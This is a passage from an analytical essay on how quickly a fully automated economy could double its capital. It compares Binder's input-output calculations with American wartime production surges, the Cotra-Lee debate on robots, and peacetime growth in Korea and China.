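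Closure is easier for larger systems, because a country can support thousands of specialised plants while a 100-tonne factory cannot. Binder gets full closure by treating the United States as a closed economy, which assumes that American industry could make every imported part by the methods in the tables. That assumption is reasonable for steel or pumps, but harder to believe for the most advanced chips, whose production depends on a few firms abroad.

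A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that chipmaking might be the main bottleneck because it is complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required, so the economy could spend far more on them without slowing its growth much. He conceded that if computing cost 1,000 times more than he assumes, it could slow growth a lot. He also said he had not investigated chips in detail and might be missing a bottleneck hidden inside a larger industry.

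That possibility applies well beyond chips, because even a table with 398 industries groups together machines that can't replace one another. A fast-growing automated economy could multiply its scarcest machines faster than the rest, as the wartime economy did with thread grinders, if those machines were identified early enough.

### Energy and materials

A single industry can usually reproduce its own product much faster than the whole economy can grow. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates a payback time for each industry, which is how long its capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, including what its suppliers need. Machine tool makers take 29 days, power stations 30, and oil and gas producers, the slowest, 41. The whole economy grows more slowly because each industry has to supply all the others as well as itself. Its maximum growth rate in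 the same calculation is 1.15 a year, which means that capital doubles in a little over seven months.

Energy sets the tightest limit. If the automated economy ran on electricity from today's solar panels, the power industry's payback time would rise to 1.6 years. The maximum growth rate would drop from 1.15 to 0.48 a year, so capital would take 17 months to double. If energy were free, the rate would be about 1.5 a year.

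The choice of energy matters because building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the recoverable oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would do catastrophic damage to the climate. Binder's earlier estimates for an electric economy, using projected 2030 costs, are 0.45 a year with solar power and four hours of battery storage, and 0.50 a year with nuclear power. He later agreed with a reader that four hours of storage is not enough for reliable power, so the solar figure is probably too high at those battery prices.

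Better technology could greatly reduce the limit. Binder sketches a solar power system of very thin panels meant to last a year, and finds that energy production alone could double in roughly ten days to a month. The system would need abundant robot labour and a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. He doesn't offer this as a doubling time for the whole economy, because robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains and might grow more slowly.

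Metals are a smaller obstacle than energy, at least for the first few doublings. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would require mining about as much again, or 800 million tonnes. The ore would be poorer, with about 0.37 percent copper compared with 0.5 percent today. In an economy ten times the size of today's, each tonne would take about 3.3 times as much mining capital. Mining is such a small part of the economy that realistic increases in the capital needed to mine all metals lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. If every kind of extraction, including oil and gas, needed 20 times as much capital, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.17 a year, and capital would take about four years to double.

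### Constant returns

The von Neumann calculation assumes that twice as many mines, factories and power plants produce twice as much, even though land and ore deposits don't double. Suppose that owners of natural resources receive 5 percent of income and that output responds to capital and resources as it does in the textbook model from the opening section. Each doubling of capital then lowers output per unit of capital by about 3 percent. After ten doublings, when capital is 1,024 times its starting level, output per unit of capital is still 71 percent of its starting level. If resource owners receive 20 percent of income instead, output per unit of capital falls by 13 percent with each doubling and is a quarter of its starting level after ten.

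So constant returns are a fair assumption for a few doublings but a poor one for many, unless production methods improve. Larger output can also make production cheaper. The American aircraft plants that received more orders became more productive, and a growing robot economy would presumably improve with experience in the same way. Binder's basic rates don't include this gain.

Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research, while automating research alone might not. Many arguments for explosive growth, usually meaning growth about ten times faster than today's, rely on AI producing new ideas at an accelerating pace. But an economy that can build its own workers can grow quickly without new ideas, as long as it has enough resources to keep output per unit of capital from falling too far.

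### What economists dispute

Many economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Open Philanthropy reviewed objections to explosive growth, including that growth of 30 percent a year is far outside the historical range, that some models imply infinite output within a finite time, that no part of the economy has grown explosively, and that limits to automation will probably prevent such growth. The objection about infinite output doesn't apply to the von Neumann calculation, which gives a constant growth rate. Wartime industries did grow explosively, but they relied on outside inputs, so their growth doesn't rebut the objection about parts of the economy.

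Limits to automation are more serious. Growth economists often treat tasks as complements, so that output depends heavily on the task people do worst or slowest. If robots could do everything in a steelworks except repair the furnace, the number of furnace repairers would eventually limit steel production. Binder replies that workers freed from other tasks could do the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short.

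Twenty-fold growth is a little over four doublings, so at one doubling a year the shortage would begin after about four years. It could come sooner if the remaining tasks need rare skills, as the wartime toolmaker Warner & Swasey found when it hired more people than it could train. Binder expects machines to have taken over the last tasks by then. That is plausible if AI keeps improving, but input-output tables can't show it.

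A participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a debate about AI and growth, doubts that economic models apply to conditions so far outside experience. Output per person grew about 2 percent a year during the twentieth century. Ten years of growth at 20 percent would fit about 90 years of growth at that rate into a decade. This doubt applies less to input-output tables than to most growth models, because the tables record methods that firms have used. But no firm has used those methods without workers, or in an economy where machinery and construction make up more than a third of output.

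The two sides also partly measure different things. Binder calculates physical output and doesn't try to convert it into gross domestic product, because prices would change so much. Haircuts and childcare could take up a growing share of spending while the number of machines doubled every year. In his view, forecasts of slow growth amount to forecasts that full automation won't happen. That seems right for forecasts based only on today's AI, but an economist could accept full automation and still expect slower growth because of energy, regulation or a lack of demand.

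One reader of the series asked who would buy so many goods if people already had all they wanted. Others answered that the owners of the machines might want weapons for an arms race or projects of their own. But a large arms programme would lengthen the doubling time of the capital that supplied it, so a state that wanted more weapons would not necessarily want the fastest growth.

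## How long the change from today's economy would take

An automated economy could double its capital in about a year only once machinery, metals and construction dominated its output. Today's economy mostly produces services and consumer goods, so it would have to shift towards those industries first. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long this shift would take in the United States. On its most plausible assumptions, energy production doubles four to five years after full automation, then doubles again in roughly half that time. At first, the growing industries rely on output diverted from other uses, much as wartime weapons plants did. Later, they grow mainly by using their own output.

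### A sector that grows inside the old economy

Binder begins with a toy model. Suppose machines can suddenly do all the work, and investors divert a fixed share of gross domestic product (GDP) each year into a fully automated sector. The sector reinvests everything it makes. Its capital then changes according to this equation:

dK/dt = g × K + i × Y

K is the automated sector's capital, g its von Neumann growth rate, Y the yearly output of the existing economy and i the share of that output that investors divert. The term i × Y is an outside input and stays the same every year. The term g × K is self-reproduction and grows with the sector. If the sector starts with nothing, its capital after t years is:

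K = (i × Y ÷ g) × (e^(g × t) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If R is the capital-output ratio, that happens when K reaches R × Y, after this many years:

T = ln(1 + g × R ÷ i) ÷ g

The numerical example uses a GDP of $30 trillion, a diverted share of 13 percent, a growth rate of 0.6 a year and a capital-output ratio of 3.

| Years | Output diverted so far ($ trillion) | Automated capital ($ trillion) | Diverted output as a share of that capital |
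|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.8 | 15.1 | 52% |
| 3 | 11.7 | 32.8 | 36% |
| 4 | 15.6 | 65.2 | 24% |
| 4.5 | 17.6 | 90.2 | 19% |

Total output doubles after four and a half years. Most of the automated capital comes from outside the sector in the first year, but by the time output has doubled, less than a fifth of the accumulated capital has come from outside. Self-reproduction starts to add more capital than diverted output does after 14 months, which is the sector's own doubling time at a growth rate of 0.6 per year. This date doesn't depend on how much output investors divert.

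The early growth rate of automated capital overstates what the sector can sustain. The capital grows 2.8-fold during the second year, which is a doubling time of eight months. By the fourth year it takes a year to double, and the doubling time then lengthens slightly towards the sustainable 14 months.

A larger seed makes the doubling happen sooner without changing g, but the effect is weak because the time depends on the logarithm of i. The run takes 8.7 years with a seed of 1 percent of GDP and 12.5 years with 0.1 percent. Binder's own figures are about five years at 13 percent and about twelve at 0.1 percent. Doubling the seed from 13 to 26 percent would save only about a year.

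Binder takes 13 percent as a rough upper limit because Americans now spend that share on new structures, equipment and housing. Diverting all of it would leave nothing to replace worn-out capital in the old economy, whose output the model holds roughly constant, so the real limit is probably lower. But a capital-output ratio of 3 is too high for the automated sector. Capital that grows by 60 percent a year must produce at least 60 cents of output per dollar, so $1.67 of it would be enough to match each dollar of the old economy's output. With that correction, the doubling would come sooner, after about 3.6 years.

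### Seventy-one industries

The more realistic model has no separate automated sector. It starts from the actual capacity of 71 American industries instead of the 398 used for the steady growth rates, which would make the calculation too slow. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much each industry produces, up to its capacity, and which industries get new capital. The planner can't use more steel or electricity than the economy makes. People keep consuming as much as they do today, existing trade continues, and all additional output goes into new capital at home.

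The planner tries to reach the fastest-growing mix of industries as soon as possible, almost regardless of what anyone ultimately wants to produce. Under the turnpike theorem in economics, a planner with enough time should move to that mix, stay there, and switch to the desired product near the end. Similarly, a driver on a long journey goes out of the way to reach a motorway because the whole trip is then faster.

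Industries grow at very different speeds, so the model gives no single date when the whole economy doubles. Binder uses utilities, mainly electricity, as the best stand-in for it, because every industry needs energy.

| Years until utilities output reaches | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current running hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing at a cost, current hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
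| Robots and computing at a cost, plants staffed round the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Utilities are slow to double because they are already large and need a lot of capital for each unit of output. With current running hours, successive doublings take 4.3, 1.9 and 1.5 years, approaching the 1.3-year doubling time that this version of the economy can sustain. By the end of the third doubling, the economy has nearly the right mix of industries.

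No real planner would do this well, as the excess orders of 1942 showed. Binder expects markets to do it instead. Investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, so prices of physical goods would rise at first. Much as in 1941, idle factories would reopen and more people might work in factories during the boom, although this time machines could do their jobs.

### Why machinery doubles in months

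In the model, machinery and primary metals double within months, years before utilities do. Both industries start small, and machinery has to grow from 1.1 to 17.1 percent of output to reach the mix of industries that grows fastest.

If total output doubled in 4.3 years while machinery's share made that whole change, machinery output would rise 31-fold, doubling every ten months. On a logarithmic scale, the change in share would account for about 80 percent of the rise and growth of the whole economy for 20 percent. These numbers are rough, and Binder warns that prices would shift too much to take the shares literally. But the split is close to that of American military spending between 1940 and 1944, when the change in share accounted for 88 percent of the rise.

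The model starts with almost no robots and passes 20 million around the fourth year. If it started with the roughly 16,000 humanoids that companies made in 2025, the number of robots would double every five months. Electricity output would only quadruple in the same four years, even with plants running round the clock.

Binder checks his figure of 20 million robots against Epoch AI's work on parts suppliers, citing 5 to 15 million humanoids a year as plausible production in 2030. His figure is a stock, so it can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's figure for yearly output. A stock of 20 million that doubles every year needs production of about 14 million a year, near the top of Epoch AI's range.

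The early growth rates for machinery and robots therefore have the same weakness as wartime rates. They mostly measure how fast a small industry can take a larger share of the economy, and they fall once it has that share. But unlike extra bombers, extra machinery adds to the country's capacity to make more capital, so a surge in machinery can lead to sustained but slower growth.

### Taking apart what already exists

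Binder also tested whether converting existing capital could shorten the change. By his count, the American economy has roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets, much of it in housing, shops, offices and hospitals, of which a fast-growing economy would need far less. He let the planner demolish any of this capital and recover a fraction of its components. Recovering a car factory's building, for example, saves the construction work needed to put up the same building elsewhere.

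This saves at most a few months, even with a recovery fraction that Binder calls unrealistically high, partly because people are using most of the existing capital. In the model, living standards can't fall, so the planner can't close a food factory. Much of the surplus capital, such as housing, is also little use for making steel. Binder puts durable goods at less than 2 percent of consumption, which looks low, and finds that letting people postpone buying them makes a negligible difference.

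During the war, cuts in civilian durable goods and investment freed metalworking plants and workers that were fairly well suited to making weapons. Weapons had been such a small part of output that this was enough to multiply weapons production many times over.

A planner who wants everything to grow can't repeat this. Electricity is already a large industry, and there is no bigger industry with idle power stations to take over. Car plants are not surplus either, because the fastest-growing mix gives motor vehicles more than three times their present share of output. Converting car plants to make robots would produce more robots sooner, but the economy would then have to replace the lost vehicle capacity.

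The two results are consistent because conversion can explain most of the growth rate of wartime weapons output while doing little to speed up the growth of all productive capital. Binder's test is therefore not evidence against a rapid conversion to robots or drones. But we also can't infer from the wartime record that an entire economy could double in months.

The few months he finds could still be an underestimate. Apart from postponed purchases of durables, consumption does not fall in any of his runs, but a government at war would cut it. The test also appears to use the version of the model in which new capital starts work immediately. In that version, a converted plant starts producing no sooner than a new one, although saving time was often the main reason to convert.

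The model also leaves some conversion uncounted. Its machinery industry covers air conditioners and farm equipment as well as machine tools, and the planner can switch freely among them. Real factories would need new equipment to switch, and Binder expects machine tools to be scarce at the start. Electronics has the same problem. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that chips in general might be easy to scale up, but that the lithography machines for the most advanced chips might not be.

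Staffing plants around the clock shortens the change more than any other method wartime governments used, and much more than dismantling plants, because it raises the output of nearly all capital at once. It cuts the time for the first doubling of utilities from 4.3 years to 2.4.

### Construction lags and saving

The figures so far assume that a factory produces from the moment someone pays for it. Binder adds a delay before new capital starts producing, and separately limits the share of GDP the economy can invest. Each cell in this table gives the years until utilities output doubles, then the years until it quadruples, assuming plants are staffed round the clock.

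| Largest share of GDP invested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above about 70% | 2.4, 3.8 | 4.1, 6.0 | 5.6, 7.8 |
| 50% | 2.6, 4.5 | 4.3, 6.6 | 5.8, 8.4 |
| 30% | 3.8, 6.6 | 5.3, 8.5 | 6.7, more than 10 |

A half-year lag delays the first doubling by a year and a half or more, because the waits add up. A new steelworks has to open before it can supply a machinery plant, which has to open before it can equip a power station. The model also starts with no projects under construction, so no new capital comes into use in the first six months. This is a little too pessimistic, since a real economy always has some projects partly built.

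Binder considers an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years realistic for crews of robots working day and night. His build-time estimates in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* leave out order backlogs, such as the multi-year waits for turbines and transformers, because backlogs reflect too little capacity rather than slow building. Leaving them out is reasonable for an economy that already has the right mix of industries, but riskier during the change, when capacity would be short for years. The 71-industry model captures such shortages only for whole industries, so a shortage of transformers alone would not appear.

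Saving has a limited effect on how long the change takes. Investing more than about 70 percent of GDP brings no further gain, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. With consumption fixed at today's level, the invested share would pass 60 percent by the second year and approach 90 percent by the fourth. Binder doubts that any real economy would hold consumption down for so long. Even if consumption rises steadily from the second year on, utilities double in about 3.2 years in one of the more demanding cases, not counting any lag.

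He describes 30 percent as roughly today's gross saving rate, but in his own toy model, American private investment is 18 percent of GDP. His run at 20 percent may therefore match present habits better, and in that run the first doubling takes just under six years without any lag. An economy with such high returns on capital would probably save more than 20 percent. He doesn't try to predict how much more, because an arms race would push saving up, while attractive new consumer goods or fear of a catastrophe would push it down.

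### Cotra and Lee on robots

All these runs begin on the day machines can do every job at the assumed cost. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated in Asterisk when AI will become self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems and their robots could keep growing in number even if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, has a median forecast of 50 years, and puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 percent.

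Lee argues that today's humanoid robots are a long way from being a working prototype. They can walk and dance, but picking something up without crushing it takes fine control of force, and human hands are full of touch sensors that robots lack. He also worries that a prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body works for decades. He gives the example of Starship, whose delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels. They seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier and still haven't, although he knows of no major breakthrough that their hardware needed.

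The price of robots strongly affects Binder's results. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. A million-dollar robot would need nearly four years of continuous work, and one that breaks down every week would not last that long without costly repairs. The first doubling in the toy model takes 6.5 years instead of 4.5 at the steady growth rate Binder finds when robots and computing both cost ten times as much. Robots that can't do the work at all would be a much bigger obstacle than expensive ones.

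Cotra thinks weak control software holds robots back more than weak bodies do. Binder agrees and points out that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with two-pronged metal hooks. Factories could also mount tools directly on robot arms instead of giving the robots hands to hold them. Lee partly agrees, saying that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps once the machines around them had bigger knobs.

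Tacit knowledge is a separate problem. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs, and much of that knowledge is not written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because chips are so profitable, and that more capable AI could learn an unfamiliar job as people do, by reading and then doing it badly until it improves. The wartime record partly supports both Lee and Cotra. New plants did learn to make bombers, but it took years, even with experienced firms in charge.

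The interviewer, Clara Collier, asked about the thousands of parts and materials further up the supply chain, where companies have less reason to automate each job. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do these jobs, much as language models learned many kinds of writing at once. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 percent of most jobs and people to do the rest. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, who would have to be in particular places, such as a mine in Chile or the crawl space under a house.

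That is a strong argument against self-sufficiency but a weaker one against rapid growth. An economy can grow with human help as long as people are alive and willing to work, and tens of millions of people are a small part of the world's workforce. Lee himself thinks AI could direct human workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. *The industrial explosion* suggests that directing workers this way might by itself raise physical output about tenfold.

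Lee and Binder are also closer on the speed of the build-up than their conclusions suggest. If the number of robots in Binder's model doubled annually from 20 million in the fourth year, it would pass 100 million after about six years, and construction lags would bring that closer to the 10 to 20 years Lee allows after a working prototype. They therefore disagree mostly about when a robot good enough to start the build-up will exist.

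Cotra and Lee named evidence that would change their minds. Lee would conclude he was wrong if the number of humanoid robots rose rapidly, even if they were mediocre, and he would also watch their cost and how easy they are to repair. Cotra would move her forecast later if general-purpose robotics stagnated for a couple of years. She would also like someone to count the people needed to keep today's AI systems running, from miners to power-plant crews, and to track whether that number falls. She guesses it is now in the tens of millions.

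## What a like-for-like comparison requires

A rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would persuade Lee that he was wrong, but it would not by itself show how companies had made the robots. They could have converted car plants, bought parts from suppliers with spare capacity, or used earlier robots to build new factories. To distinguish these possibilities, we need to ask the same questions about every case.

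### The cases side by side

The doubling times in this table are for yearly output, except in the last row. The final column gives the doubling time implied by the growth of the capital used to make the product.

| What the figures count | Starting level | Doubling time | Main source of growth | Outside inputs | What ended the rise | Doubling time of underlying capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
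| US munitions, 1940–44 | $2.8 billion a year | 11 months | Larger share of the economy | Labour, metals and machines | Scarce labour, level orders | 19 years (business capital) |
| US aircraft by weight, 1940–44 | 24.6 million pounds a year | 9 months | New plant | Machine tools, aluminium, public money | Level orders | 13 months (floor space) |
| US synthetic rubber, 1942–45 | 28,000 tons a year | 7 months | New plant | Chemicals, refinery equipment | Demand met | Unknown |
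| US machine tools, 1939–42 | $200 million a year | 12–14 months | More workers, hours and floor space | Metals, castings, motors | Weapons plants had enough tools | About 7 years (installed machines) |
| German armaments, 1942–44 | Index of 100 | 17 months | Earlier investment, more labour | Forced labour, occupied countries | Bombing, lost territory | About 9 years (seven aircraft firms) |
| Russian tank deliveries since 2022 | Unknown; 1,500 a year by early 2024 | Unknown | Refurbishment | Soviet-built tanks | Emptying depots | Unknown |
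| Ukrainian drones, 2023–24 | 300,000 a year | 4 months | Assembly of bought parts | Chinese parts | Still rising in 2025 | Unknown |
| US 155 mm shells, 2022–25 | 14,000 a month | 2 years | Extra shifts, new equipment | Machinery, explosives | New plants late | Unknown |
| Humanoid robots, 2022–25 | A few hundred a year | 6 months | New production lines | Reducers, motors, chips | Still rising | Unknown |
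| Automated US economy (calculated) | $34 trillion of capital | 14 months | Self-reproduction | None | No end in the calculation | 14 months |

Each historical row counts one class of goods that was small relative to the economy supplying it. The main difference is how much the capital behind each product grew. Floor space in aircraft factories grew almost as fast as aircraft output, while American business capital would have taken about 20 times as long to double as munitions output did. The increases also ended for different reasons. Russia is running out of tanks to repair, a physical limit, while American toolmakers slowed down because their customers had enough machines.

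### What to count

A fair comparison measures the same quantity on both sides, preferably all the capital needed for further growth. Otherwise, a growing stock of products can be mistaken for growing capital. Official statistics make this mistake easy because they count weapons as capital. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Fixed Reproducible Tangible Wealth in the United States, 1925–94* (1999) includes bombers, tanks and warships in the government's equipment.

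Wartime investment figures vary widely depending on what they count as capital. In *Wartime Socialization of Investment*, Higgs (2004) reports net government investment of $99.4 billion for 1942–45 and net private investment of minus $6.2 billion. He argues that most of the government's investment had little or no value beyond winning the war. Spending on manufacturing plant and equipment was just over $17 billion, according to FEE, an American free-market foundation. In *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt say that plant and equipment took 70 percent of federal spending in 1943, which is possible only if the figure includes weapons.

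The count should cover the whole capital stock because a country can build one kind of capital by neglecting another. Field finds that government capital such as roads, bridges and water systems grew by 4.17 percent a year from 1929 to 1941 but only 0.15 percent a year from 1941 to 1948. Housing starts fell from 533,200 in 1941 to 114,600 in 1944.

The boundary must also include suppliers, power and labour. Otherwise, an industry that relies on large, slow-growing suppliers will seem able to multiply on its own. The output figures below come from Losman and colleagues.

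| Product | US output in 1944 (1939 = 1) | Output doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 28 | 12 months |
| Aluminium | 4.7 | 27 months |
| Industrial chemicals | 3.4 | 34 months |
| Steel | 2.0 | 5 years |
| Soft coal | 1.6 | 8 years |
| Crude oil | 1.3 | 12 years |

Aircraft output could rise 28-fold because aircraft needed only a small part of the country's steel, coal and oil. In an economy where everything grows together, steel and power have to grow as fast as the factories that use them. The lower rows aren't upper limits on growth, though, since nobody was trying to expand coal or oil production as fast as possible.

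### What to subtract and hold constant

A like-for-like comparison must exclude outside inputs and goods taken from stock, because including them would credit an industry with growth that happened elsewhere. For Russian tanks, this simply means counting only newly built ones.

Even a robot maker that pays for its own machine tools can grow only as fast as toolmakers can supply them. The comparison should therefore add the toolmakers' capital to the robot maker's, then the capital of the toolmakers' suppliers, and so on until it covers every important input.

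Running hours should stay constant, because extra shifts raise output without adding any capital. Calculated growth rates also depend on running hours. With free labour, the doubling time in *The AI Industrial Explosion* falls from 14 months at current hours to 11 if plants ran at full capacity during their existing shifts, and to six if they ran continuously.

Depreciation matters most when growth is slow. American firms were still buying machines and buildings in 1943, yet FEE gives net private investment for that year as minus $4.1 billion. The Bureau of Economic Analysis assumes that metalworking machines outside manufacturing lose 12.25 percent of their value a year and industrial buildings 3.14 percent. If a firm's capital is half machines and half buildings, and each year it adds new capital worth 10 percent of the stock, its capital would take 30 years to double, compared with seven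 if there were no depreciation. If the firm added 70 percent a year, depreciation would lengthen the doubling time only from 16 months to 17.

The comparison should include construction time, because a count that starts when a plant opens leaves out the years spent building it. At Willow Run, counting from the first bomber would omit more than a year and a half of planning and building. Starting the count too late can also give new managers credit for plants their predecessors ordered, as happened with Speer's index.

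Finally, the comparison has to follow a system through several doublings, because growth from a tiny base is easy and is a poor guide to what happens once the industry is large. Donald Nelson, who later ran the War Production Board, called the American munitions industry of early 1940 "only a token industry", according to FEE.

The choice of starting year can change the result completely. In Field's figures, American firms made about 7,000 machine tools a year during the Depression and 110,000 in 1940, and by August 1942 they were making them at a rate of 365,000 a year. That is a 52-fold rise from the Depression level but only 3.3-fold from 1940. For synthetic rubber, Field's figures show a 33-fold rise from 1942 to 1945, from 28,000 tons to 922,000, which is a third of the rise that Epoch AI's rate implies over three years. (He prints millions of tons, but must mean thousands.)

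### Munitions without the change in share and hours

American munitions output rose 22-fold between 1940 and 1944, as munitions went from 2.1 to 29.8 percent of GDP. If that share had stayed at 2.1 percent, munitions output would have grown by 52 percent, the same as GDP.

The effect of longer hours is harder to remove because no agency recorded how long all the country's machines ran. The table therefore uses three assumed increases: 5 percent (the rise in hours per worker across the economy), 15 percent (the rise in the working week in weapons industries) and 45 percent (the rise in running hours at the median airframe plant).

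| Measure | Rise, 1940–44 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions output | 22-fold | 11 months |
| Share of GDP held constant | 1.52-fold | 6.6 years |
| Also removing 5% longer hours | 1.45-fold | 7.5 years |
| Also removing 15% longer hours | 1.32-fold | 10 years |
| Also removing 45% longer hours | 1.05-fold | 60 years |
| Business capital, for comparison | 1.16-fold | 19 years |

The 45 percent figure is surely too high for the whole economy, since few farms or shops added a night shift. A corrected doubling time of seven to ten years is more plausible, though it still includes the effects of idle plants reopening and any gains in productivity. Share of output is also only a proxy for share of capital. But the correction is so large that better data would be unlikely to bring the result back near 11 months.

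A change in share can also reverse quickly. By Field's count, transport equipment other than cars, including aircraft and ships, rose from 2.2 percent of manufacturing output in 1941 to 20.7 percent in 1944. By 1948 its share had fallen to 2.7 percent.

### Wartime capital and the methods of 1947

Business capital grew at a rate of about 0.04 a year between 1940 and 1944. Binder's finding for 1947 implies that a rate above 1.2 a year was possible at ordinary running hours, if labour were free and all output were used to make capital grow as fast as possible. The table below divides the gap into steps, based on what would have happened if Americans had used their wartime output differently.

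| Use of output, 1941–44 | Business capital in 1944 (1940 = 1) | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 1.16 | 0.04 |
| New capital instead of munitions | 2.5 | 0.23 |
| New capital instead of all military spending | 3.2 | 0.29 |
| New capital instead of everything else | 6.7 | 0.48 |
| Methods of 1947, free labour, full reinvestment | more than 120 | more than 1.2 |

In the three middle rows, each year's output stays at its actual level, as if nobody were available to run the added capital. The calculations also assume that 7 percent of the added capital wears out each year, and that prices rose by about three-quarters between 1943, the base year of the output figures, and 1958, the base year of the capital figures.

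Taken in this order, military spending accounts for about a fifth of the gap in growth rates and civilian uses of output for about a sixth. The remaining three-fifths comes mainly from scarce labour. These shares depend heavily on the order, however. If labour had become unlimited while people kept using output as they did, almost none of the extra output would have become capital, and the growth rate would have stayed near 0.04. Unlimited labour adds little to growth unless people reinvest the extra output, and if they reinvest heavily without more labour, there are soon more machines than the workers can run.

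The war tied up much of the labour. In the fiscal years 1943 to 1945, about four-tenths of the labour force was producing neither consumer goods nor capital that could yield them, according to the Independent Institute, another free-market research group. Moving all of these people to other work would have enlarged the rest of the workforce by two-thirds, which is too few workers to staff even one doubling of capital with the same number of workers per machine.

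The steps are rough because they rely on the assumption that the economy could replace services such as haircuts with an equal value of machinery such as lathes, and because they leave roads and public power stations out of capital. The economy also could not have reached the last row in four years, because it would first have had to build up its machinery and metals industries.

### Questions about the next two or three years

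Surge rates are still the better guide to how many weapons or robots could exist within a few years. A government worried about a rival's drones in 2028 should study the rival's convertible plants, stocks and foreign suppliers, because these will provide most of the drones. Epoch AI uses surge rates over a similar period, and its wartime cases suggest that fast growth can continue for years if demand lasts.

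A war can also end before capital doubles. Field reports that the United States made about 276,000 military aircraft between 1942 and 1945, and Losman and colleagues report that it made roughly 60 percent of all Allied combat munitions in 1944. US business capital had grown by only 16 percent since 1940.

Suppose two countries have equal amounts of capital and use 2 percent of it to make weapons. Over two years, one raises that share to 40 percent without adding capital, so its weapons output rises 20-fold. The other doubles its capital every year but keeps the share at 2 percent, so its output rises fourfold. The country that converted now makes five times as many weapons as the other. If both had converted, the country with growing capital would make four times as many as the other. Binder similarly writes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times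 the production. Conversion is likely to decide a short contest if only one side does it, while growth in capital matters more in a long contest or when both sides have converted.

Wartime records also show how quickly people can retool and organise, information that is missing from any calculation of how fast capital can reproduce itself. Losman and colleagues mention silverware makers that switched to surgical instruments, a refrigerator maker that produced machine guns, and a burial vault maker that produced 100-pound bombs.

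However, these firms were making products that already worked. According to Field, every military aircraft the United States used on a large scale in the war had been fully designed before Pearl Harbor. Forecasters who apply surge rates to robots should therefore start from the date a robot worth mass-producing exists, which may be years away.

Input-output tables have been used to study both production surges and self-reproduction. Binder recounts that American military planners, worried about war with the Soviet Union, adopted them to study how fast industry could remobilise. His growth rates for an automated economy come from later versions of those tables.

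### Why a surge rate sets no bound

Kokotajlo's proposed lower bound, wartime rates adjusted upward for better management, is most plausible while there are still plants to convert. It doesn't apply to self-reproduction.

Weapons output can surge because a larger share of capacity goes to weapons, hours increase or output per hour rises, so a given growth rate for weapons is compatible with almost any growth rate for capital. American business capital grew far more slowly than munitions output during the war, which means the surge rate is not a lower bound on the growth rate of capital.

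Capital can also grow faster than weapons output. If an economy doubles its capital in a year but cuts the share used to make weapons from 10 to 5 percent, it makes no more weapons than before. The calculated rate for the methods of 1947 would double capital in under seven months, faster than munitions output doubled during the war. Wartime rates are therefore not an upper bound on capital growth either.

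### Capital growth in peacetime

National capital stocks in fast-industrialising countries come closer to meeting the requirements. The economist Alwyn Young estimated in *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995) that South Korea's capital outside agriculture grew by 13.7 percent a year between 1966 and 1990. At that rate it doubled about every five years, or almost five times over the period, so a tiny starting level can't explain the result. His estimate covers a wide range of industries and deducts depreciation.

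Korea does less well on outside inputs. Labour outside agriculture grew by about 6 percent a year, partly because people left farming, and Korean firms imported many of their advanced machines. They paid for much of this machinery with exports, but the foreign factories that made it are not part of the Korean capital stock.

Koreans also consumed most of what they produced. As a rough average, suppose they invested 30 percent of output while 5 percent of capital wore out each year. On those assumptions, yearly output was about 0.62 times the capital stock, and investing all of it would have raised capital's growth to about 0.57 a year, a doubling time of a little over 14 months. Korea did not have the workers for such growth, but the rate is close to the 0.61 from the American tables with free labour. The match may be partly luck, since both assumptions are round numbers, though the two estimates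 come from different countries, periods and methods.

Every industry uses electricity, and measuring its output avoids the problem of valuing old machines. Official figures put China's generation at about 1,360 terawatt-hours in 2000, 2,870 in 2006 and 5,800 in 2014. The first doubling took about six years and the second about eight, while China still relied on human workers and did not fully reinvest its output. In Binder's model of the United States, the first doubling takes four to five years after full automation, and the second takes about two more. The Chinese figures make a first doubling on that schedule easier to believe, although China started with far less electricity per person. They are not a precedent for the faster second doubling, which depends on machines having replaced the workers.
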